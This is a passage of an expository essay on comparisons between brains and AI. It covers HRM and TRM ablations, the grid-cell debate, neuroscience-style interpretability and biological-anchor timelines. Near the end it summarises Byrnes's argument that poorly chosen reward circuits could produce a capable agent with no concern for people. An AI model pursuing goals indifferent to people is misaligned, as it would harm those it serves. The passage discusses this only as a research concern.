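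HRM has 27 million adjustable numbers, divided between two small transformers. If x is the puzzle, l the state of the fast module and h the state of the slow one, the updates are

l ← F(l, h, x), at every step

h ← S(h, l), once every T steps

In the published experiments, each round had two cycles, and in each cycle the fast module ran twice (T = 2) and the slow module once. After each round, HRM computes an answer from h. An outer loop feeds both states into another round, up to 16 times. Training adjusts the weights after every round, and HRM learns when to stop.

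The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model of the time, and 21% for an ordinary transformer of HRM's size. Large language models have since scored far higher, but the comparison with the small transformer is the one relevant to the brain. It cannot show that the two modules helped, because Wang and colleagues added them at the same time as the loop and its stopping rule.

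Wang and colleagues compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with the cortex of mice. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's activity had an effective dimensionality of about 90 and the fast module's about 30, a ratio of 3.0. The corresponding ratio between high and low areas of mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained HRM the two modules were nearly equal, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational.

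### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that the network was impressive for its size. It solved 32% of 100 hidden puzzles, whereas a system that had overfitted the public ones might have solved about 10%. The team then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

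| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one transformer of equal size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Train with two rounds of the outer loop instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Train with eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the examples from the test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The loop therefore contributed far more than the hierarchy. The 5 points may overstate the hierarchy's contribution, because HRM does more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. With a single round, the two models scored the same.

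Unexpectedly, much of the loop's benefit came from better training rather than from running more rounds on each puzzle at test time. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points.

ARC Prize also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives an identifier for the puzzle instead of the puzzle's examples. It has to learn during training which rule goes with each identifier, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier is new. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the network examples had worked well on larger datasets, but that identifiers worked much better with as little data as ARC provides. ARC Prize does not report any answer from them about the hierarchy.

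Wang and colleagues link the loop to feedback connections in the brain and to rhythms that may control when it learns, so Sapient could argue that the loop is brain-inspired too. But the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had a similar loop and stopping rule. An ablation can show that a loop affects the result, but not that engineers needed to know about the cortex to think of it.

### A smaller network without the biology

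In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* dropped the biological argument altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network that works with the question, a current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once, and does this three times per round for up to 16 rounds.

| Test | HRM, 27 million adjustable numbers | TRM, 7 million |
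|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 74.7% |

A variant without attention reached 87.4% on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau complains that the HRM paper's biological justification, without an ablation table, made it hard to tell which parts of the model helped and why. TRM's design suggests a simpler interpretation of HRM, in which the slow module holds the current answer and the fast module holds the intermediate steps. This could also explain HRM's resemblance to mouse cortex. The slow module's dimensionality rose as Wang and colleagues included more Sudoku puzzles in their analysis, as expected if the module stores answers, since each puzzle has a different one.

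Later work supports the loop, rather than the hierarchy, as the source of HRM's performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked how five networks' answers changed over 16 rounds. HRM and two recurrent transformers without its hierarchy came steadily closer to the solution, while the other two networks stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. TRM won the top paper award in the benchmark's annual competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

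### Grid cells and the choice of target

Neuroscientists can make the same mistake when they use a network to explain the brain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an area that sends input to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

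*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration, which means tracking your position by adding up your movements. In a corridor with positions 0 to 11, one module could have three cells whose pattern repeats every three positions, and another could have four cells whose pattern repeats every four. If the cells are numbered from 0, cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second are active at position 7. A step forward activates the next cell in each module, so cells 2 and 0 become active, a combination that occurs only at position 8. Seven cells can thus represent twelve positions, and the same updating rule works at all of them. Mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at path integration, which is good evidence that animals use the cells for it.

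In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Other groups reported similar results, and some used the argument from task optimisation to conclude that path integration explains why brains have grid cells.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how generally the result holds. They trained more than 11,000 networks to report an animal's position in a simulated arena, given its starting point and velocity. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid units, even though the researchers counted a network as grid-like if a single unit passed the threshold.

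Whether grids appeared depended on the format in which the networks had to output the position. Grids did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of simulated place cells that were each active around one location with a simple bell-shaped response. They did appear when the researchers gave each simulated place cell a ring of inhibition around its centre, but only for some settings. Real place cells have no such ring, and adding it did not make the networks better at tracking position.

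The ring matters because it favours one wavelength. Suppose a simulated place cell's activity at distance d from its centre is

a(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) − ¼ exp(−d² / 8σ²)

The first term is a central bump of width σ, and the second is inhibition that is twice as wide and a quarter as strong. Mathematically, this shape is a sum of waves, and the strength of the waves of length λ is proportional to

exp(−q² / 2) − exp(−2q²), where q = 2πσ / λ

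This is almost zero for very long waves and greatest at q ≈ 0.96, where λ is about 6.5σ. A network that has to reproduce these targets therefore uses mainly waves of one length, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice. Without the inhibition, only the first term remains and the longest waves are the strongest, so no particular spacing stands out.

Doubling σ, the width of the target, doubles the favoured wavelength. Schaeffer and colleagues found that researchers set the grid's spacing when they chose this width, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Each network also learned only one spacing, whereas animals have several modules with different spacings.

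### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link to path integration. They treat the ring and a rule that units cannot have negative activity as simple, biologically plausible constraints, and explain mathematically why the two together favour triangular lattices. They criticise Banino's networks, whose units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. In their own networks, removing the most grid-like units made position tracking much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect.

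Sorscher's group had also replied directly to the 2022 paper, reporting that grids survive changes in the width of the target. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) say the group mistook their criticism for a complaint about fine-tuning. The group had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found the grids very sensitive to width.

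Their main objection is that the training targets already contain the lattice. Networks that receive no velocity signal, and so cannot do path integration, also develop the lattice when trained on such targets. Sorscher and colleagues show this too, in a network that only converts one code for position into another. If the lattice forms without path integration, then path integration alone cannot be what produced it.

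Sorscher and colleagues' model also predicted the activity of neurons in rats' entorhinal cortex almost as well as neurons from other rats did. But random patterns that shared only the recordings' basic statistics did too, so the model's good predictions are not evidence that it has the right mechanism.

Path integration does seem to be part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington report that without it, targets with a ring produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. Several modules emerge only under further constraints, and one of the two models that produce them comes from Schaeffer's own group. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that also allows path integration and respects biological limits, such as low firing rates.

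It is still unclear how the networks track position. In some networks of the standard type, units that fire in stripes track position, and the network can work without its grid units. This is hard to reconcile with the removal experiment by Sorscher and colleagues, and it differs from the best-supported account of the brain, in which grid cells are essential. A trained network can therefore contain units that look like grid cells but have a different function.

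### Testing a claimed debt to the brain

A short procedure would have caught the problem in both cases.

1. Name the borrowed feature precisely enough that someone could remove it. "Two modules that update at different rates" is precise enough, but "inspired by the cortex" is not.
2. Remove the feature, or replace it with the plainest alternative, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Match the two systems in size and in computation.
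4. Compare them on the same tasks, over several training runs.

When a network is supposed to explain the brain, the thing to remove is the task that researchers credit with producing the resemblance.

Matching computation is easy to overlook when a network reuses its weights. HRM has four layers in each module, six module updates per round and up to 16 rounds, so a puzzle can pass through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, compared with eight in the original comparison's transformer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise warns that reusing weights makes a network smaller without greatly reducing the computation needed to run it.

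HRM's learning rule is a good case for the procedure because Sapient justified it on biological grounds and there is a published ablation. HRM solves puzzles rather than writing text, but its modules are transformers with many of the same components as current language models. Wang and colleagues traced errors back only through the last update of each module, because backpropagation requires storing the whole recent history, which a brain is unlikely to do.

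Jolicoeur-Martineau compared this rule with tracing errors through all seven updates in a cycle, using two versions of TRM with the same depth and 5 million adjustable numbers each. On Sudoku, the version with the more brain-like rule scored 56.5% and the other scored 87.4%. The comparison covers only one type of puzzle, and the rule saves memory, which could matter in larger networks.

In the same set of ablations, a version of TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM, scored 82.4% on Sudoku. This comparison fails the third step, because a second network doubles the number of adjustable numbers. With only 1,000 training puzzles, larger networks tended to overfit, and a single network with twice as many layers scored 79.5%. The separate networks did not help, but the drop of five points may be due to the added size rather than the division of labour.

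## Studying networks with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have borrowed several methods from neuroscience. They remove parts of a network to find out what those parts contributed, record single units, search for the inputs that activate them most, and decode information from many units together. A network doesn't have to resemble a brain for these methods to work on it. But neuroscientists can rarely check whether the methods give correct answers, because nobody knows in detail how a brain works.

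### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to a machine that engineers understand at every level. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, and tracked all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Neuroscientists call the removal of a part a lesion. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay switched on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game, so by the usual reasoning about lesions, some of them would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

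That conclusion is wrong, because the chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders. Suppose one transistor matters only when an addition carries a one into the highest digit, and that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong does such an addition before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong in the experiment, but it would also stop any other program that needed the carry. The lesion shows that the game depends on the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor does.

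Recording was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game.

Some analyses produced correct findings. One method infers influence from whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of which followed the chip's clock. But these findings fell far short of what an engineering student knows about how a processor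 works.

Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. They think they would have learned more from the lesions if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and that it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders.

They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. A processor is an especially hard case for lesion studies because the games it runs differ due to programs stored outside the chip. Brain areas are more specialised than a processor's parts, so a lesion that affects only one ability may be better evidence of what the damaged area does. The experiment shows that inferring function from lesions can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in brains.

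### Does a unit stand for a concept?

Neuroscientists have traditionally started by finding out what a single neuron responds to, as Hubel and Wiesel did in the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers started the same way with a network's units, which they usually call neurons. In feature visualisation, they adjust an image until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, much as other researchers designed images to drive neurons in V4. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* compares feature visualisation to measuring a neuron's tuning curve. Some units responded to curves at a particular angle, and others detected cars by combining evidence of windows, wheels and a car body.

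A unit that responds to cats may still contribute little to recognising them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the category that excites it most, and b is its average for all other categories. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

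The researchers silenced units one at a time in three image networks and measured how much performance dropped. In a small network that read digits, a unit's selectivity barely correlated with its importance (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units tended to be less important (a correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

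Such experiments can mislead when two units do the same job, because removing either one changes little. They also show only what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training by adding a term to the loss function that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another network, it cut average selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level and lowered accuracy by only about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

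Image networks therefore don't need units that stand for categories, though they may still need ones that stand for simpler features. A unit that detects wheels would have a low selectivity score, because cars, lorries and bicycles all have wheels. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which removing units tuned to the angle of edges did more damage than removing less tuned ones.

### More concepts than units

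Many units also respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one unit in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such units polysemantic. The main explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several units.

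For example, two units can represent three features if their activity can be positive or negative:

- wheel: (1, 0)
- fur: (−0.5, 0.87)
- leaf: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the units' activity by that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only a wheel is present, the readings are 1 for wheel and −0.5 for each of the others, and a rectifier turns the negative readings into zero. If wheel and fur are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme works well if features rarely occur together. But the first unit is part of all three features' patterns, so it can't be labeled with one concept.

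If networks work this way, researchers need to recover the features from the mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to do this. It converts a layer's activity x into a longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from f:

f = g(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of f are zero. In the example, a successful autoencoder would recover wheel, fur and leaf from the two units' activity.

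However, the autoencoder only approximates the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that it leaves errors nobody can interpret, and that its features can be polysemantic too. It also has to be trained separately, so using it to follow a network throughout training takes a lot of computation.

### The return to single units

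Arora and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were necessary by studying how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, left the top ones alone and fixed the rest at their average activity. They then measured how much of the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs remained. If the gap is 4 points in the intact model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.8 with only the top units left alone, the fraction that remains is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95.

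About 200 units were enough for a nearly perfect score, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Units looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured activity after the layer had mixed the units' outputs. Measuring it before the mixing made the selected sets of units about a hundred times smaller.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated a unit's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

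Cammarata proposes instead that a unit first responds to one thing and later to related things. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final unit might think it responded to unrelated things.

His second line of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

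The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with how much weak activity the auditor includes and what the auditor treats as one job. "Related" is also a loose standard, because someone looking at a list of passages can often find a link between them. A better test is whether a description of a unit predicts what the unit will do next.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on units and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, stands out from random text. In a harder test, the model predicted a unit's strong activity token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activity with the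 predictions. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the unit as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

The harder test resembles a standard Jonas and Kording mention for brains, that scientists understand a part once they can replace it with an artificial one. The descriptions only partly meet that standard, and only when the unit is strongly active.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme at Anthropic, studied what each unit contributes rather than what activates it. An active unit adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the list that represents the current token. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model is ready to express. They tested their interpretations by switching units off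 or moving their outputs to other layers.

One unit in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the unit contributed "John", though an automated description of what activates it had not mentioned the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

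This 1% and Cammarata's estimate come from different methods, so the first is not a more precise version of the second. The "John" unit, for example, has two unrelated triggers but one contribution, so it could count as polysemantic by one method and not by the other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in a text corrupts the J-lens's averages, and they have developed an improved version of the lens.

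Single units are already useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

But understanding the units does not make a whole computation easy to follow. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of units in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many units 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

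This is consistent with most units having one job, but it limits how much we can learn from knowing those jobs, because nobody can follow 286,000 contributions to a single token one by one. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 processor because they know how its transistors form adders and registers, as well as what each transistor does. Arora and colleagues' 200 units are encouraging because they account for a specific choice, though choosing between "is" and "are" is much simpler than most of what language models do.

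### Experiments that are impossible in a brain

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every unit, copy the network, change one number and rerun the same input from the same state. Shone and Dunlap could move a unit's output to another layer, which is not practical in an animal. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights for each setting they tested, whereas neuroscientists cannot raise the same animal 20 times with a different learning rule. A lesioned brain may also reorganise so that another region takes over the lost function.

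Repeatable experiments also let researchers isolate a single computation. "The parents" and "The parent" differ in little besides grammatical number, so a unit that changes the choice of verb probably has something to do with number. Jonas and Kording had wanted to isolate a single computation in their chip, but starting up Donkey Kong involves many at once.

When researchers remove a unit's activity, they have to decide what to replace it with. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Arora and colleagues mostly used averages, because setting units to zero can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Two teams could therefore disagree about a unit's importance because they replaced its activity differently.

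The same access helps researchers test theories from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while much more goes on automatically. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens to look for a similar division in language models. They read and changed the models' internal representations and found a privileged set that the models could report and use flexibly. The researchers take no position on whether this relates to subjective experience.

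### What neuroscience has taken back

Neuroscientists use networks as encoding models and model organisms, and they can also use them to test their methods. Jonas and Kording recommend trying an analysis on an artificial system where the answer is known before trusting it on a brain. Avitan and Golan did this for model comparison in a simulation, and found that the best-fitting network was often the wrong one. Such tests are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones, because a method that works on a network may still fail on noisy recordings from a small sample of neurons.

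The shift away from single neurons is harder to credit to AI. Morcos and colleagues cite earlier brain studies that decoded information from groups of neurons that were not very selective individually. Neuroscientists were already studying populations of neurons when interpretability researchers began to doubt that single units stand for concepts.

Arora and colleagues traced computations through a language model. Doing the same in a brain would be much harder, partly because neuroscientists don't know which larger parts to look for. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response to the microprocessor study, describes how engineers could work out what each module of a chip does and then combine the descriptions using the wiring diagram. Nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain would be, or whether a brain can be divided that way.

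## Brain comparisons in AI forecasts and in arguments about AI safety

Researchers also use the brain to predict what AI will do. Forecasters use the amount of computation a brain performs to estimate how much a machine needs. Sceptics argue that AI will fail at some task because it lacks a part of the brain. Safety researchers try to infer from childhood and evolution what goals trained systems will develop. These arguments all use the comparison as evidence, so they work only if the brain and the machine share the property that the conclusion depends on.

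### From a brain's computation to a date

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her starting point is an estimate of how much the brain computes. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method counts the signals that synapses pass on. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each passes on 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the total is between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations (single additions or multiplications) to imitate each signal,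 it needs very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. This is an estimate of what would be enough for a computer, and it does not imply that the brain itself works by doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The simplest of Cotra's anchors treats growing up as a training run. An adult of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so

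10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then reduced the probability of amounts so small that companies would probably have tried them already, which raised the median to about 10²⁸.

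Turning this into a date requires three growth rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Cotra's assumptions: the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and after 2025 spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Together these make about 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. If developers could afford the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations in 2025, they would reach 10²⁸ after 6.6 doublings, in 2030. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, the target becomes 10²⁹ and the date moves to late 2032.

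Cotra put more weight on anchors that combine the brain's speed with the way networks learn:

training operations = F × H × N

Here F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of human-equivalent experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10¹³ examples, the total is about 10³¹ operations.

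| Anchor | Median number of operations | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

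The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor assumes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm (10⁴ operations a second), over 10¹⁶ seconds.

In the brain-sized networks, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation changes the training computation about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more examples. At 1.3 doublings a year, that moves the date by five years. The horizon matters more, because Cotra considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible, a billionfold range that corresponds to 23 years of growth. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the combined result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

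### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected forecasts based on the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to expect it when a computer can match the brain's number of operations. He also argued that the computation AI needs depends on how much engineers know about building it, which nobody can graph.

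He also pointed to an earlier failed forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, mostly from studies of the retina, that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this level and human-level AI would follow around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow as predicted.

Cotra's defenders reply that computation, unlike electrical power, has improved AI in a regular way. They also treat her date as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI explains that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so if it would work by 2050, someone may find a more efficient method before then. Yudkowsky answered that this approach might not work at any size, and suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since far surpassed GPT-3, although engineers also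 changed how they train them.

Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040 in 2022. In January 2026 she made predictions for the year, and within weeks she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that she came close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. This was the main error in her model, and it had nothing to do with the brain. Her rate came mainly from a study of how little computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet's performance on photographs, which was by then an easy task with little left to improve. Efficiency at the frontier grew about threefold a year, rather than the 1.3-fold she had forecast. Effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox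 put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

Cotra also expected hardware growth to slow, but it has not. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Her assumptions about prices and spending after 2025 imply less than twofold growth a year, though in the computing power used for single training runs rather than in total capacity.

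GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years would multiply that by 1.5 million, to 1.5 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. This total is above the median for the lifetime anchor, yet no model has transformed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It is about 70 times below the median for the shortest horizon, yet by late 2026 AI agents often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Cotra's formula suggests that models would have needed over 10³⁴ operations if they could learn day-long tasks only from day-long examples. Much of what they learned from short stretches of text must therefore have carried over to longer work, a possibility she had considered but not favoured.

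The forecast's record is good evidence for extrapolating trends in computation, but it provides little evidence about the brain. According to Alexander, keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours or days would barely change the predicted dates. Some forecasters no longer use brain comparisons. The AI Futures Project, for example, bases its estimate of the computation needed on the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

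### Arguments from a missing part

Sceptics about AI often argue that it cannot do something because people do it with a part of the body or brain that AI lacks. This argument works only if it identifies that part's job correctly and nothing else can do the job. In 1953 surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still reason and hold a conversation. A machine without a hippocampus might likewise lack lasting memories and still be good at mathematics.

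In August 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in *AI And The Limits Of Language* that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", because most human knowledge comes from seeing and acting rather than from words. That January, LeCun had given the podcaster Lex Fridman an example. He doubted that even a far larger GPT could learn from text that pushing a table also moves the things on it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly the next year.

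In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is intractable. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the problem, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Browning and LeCun could fairly point out that leading models no longer learn from language alone, but also from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers. However, they made their prediction because they thought such systems could have only a shallow understanding, and a system without a body has now solved a problem that defeated the experts, though their argument remains much stronger for physical skills.

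As part of his complaint that language models cannot learn on the job, Richard Sutton argued in his September 2025 interview with Patel that unexpected events do not change them. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this claim because it consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model could not have scored so well without changing its behaviour after surprises, though Sutton could decline to call this learning because the model's weights stay fixed during a game.

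A narrower version of the argument is still persuasive. Patel wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models do not improve with months of practice as an employee does. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and writing notes for the next. No set of notes would let a beginner play well. This argument is based on an ability that most systems still lack, rather than on a missing brain part. It implies that AI will struggle in jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge, but not that it will fail at hard problems it can finish in one attempt, such as a proof.

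### What reward teaches people and machines

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Humans are the only intelligent agents whose values researchers can study at length, but different influences shape the values of humans and AI systems.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who proposed the innate flinch circuit described earlier, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, learns nearly everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply rewards such as the pleasure of food or company. If engineers built AI this way, they would have to design the reward circuits themselves. Byrnes expects most of the rewards they might choose to produce a capable agent with no concern for people, so he wants neuroscientists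 to find out how innate circuits give rise to compassion.

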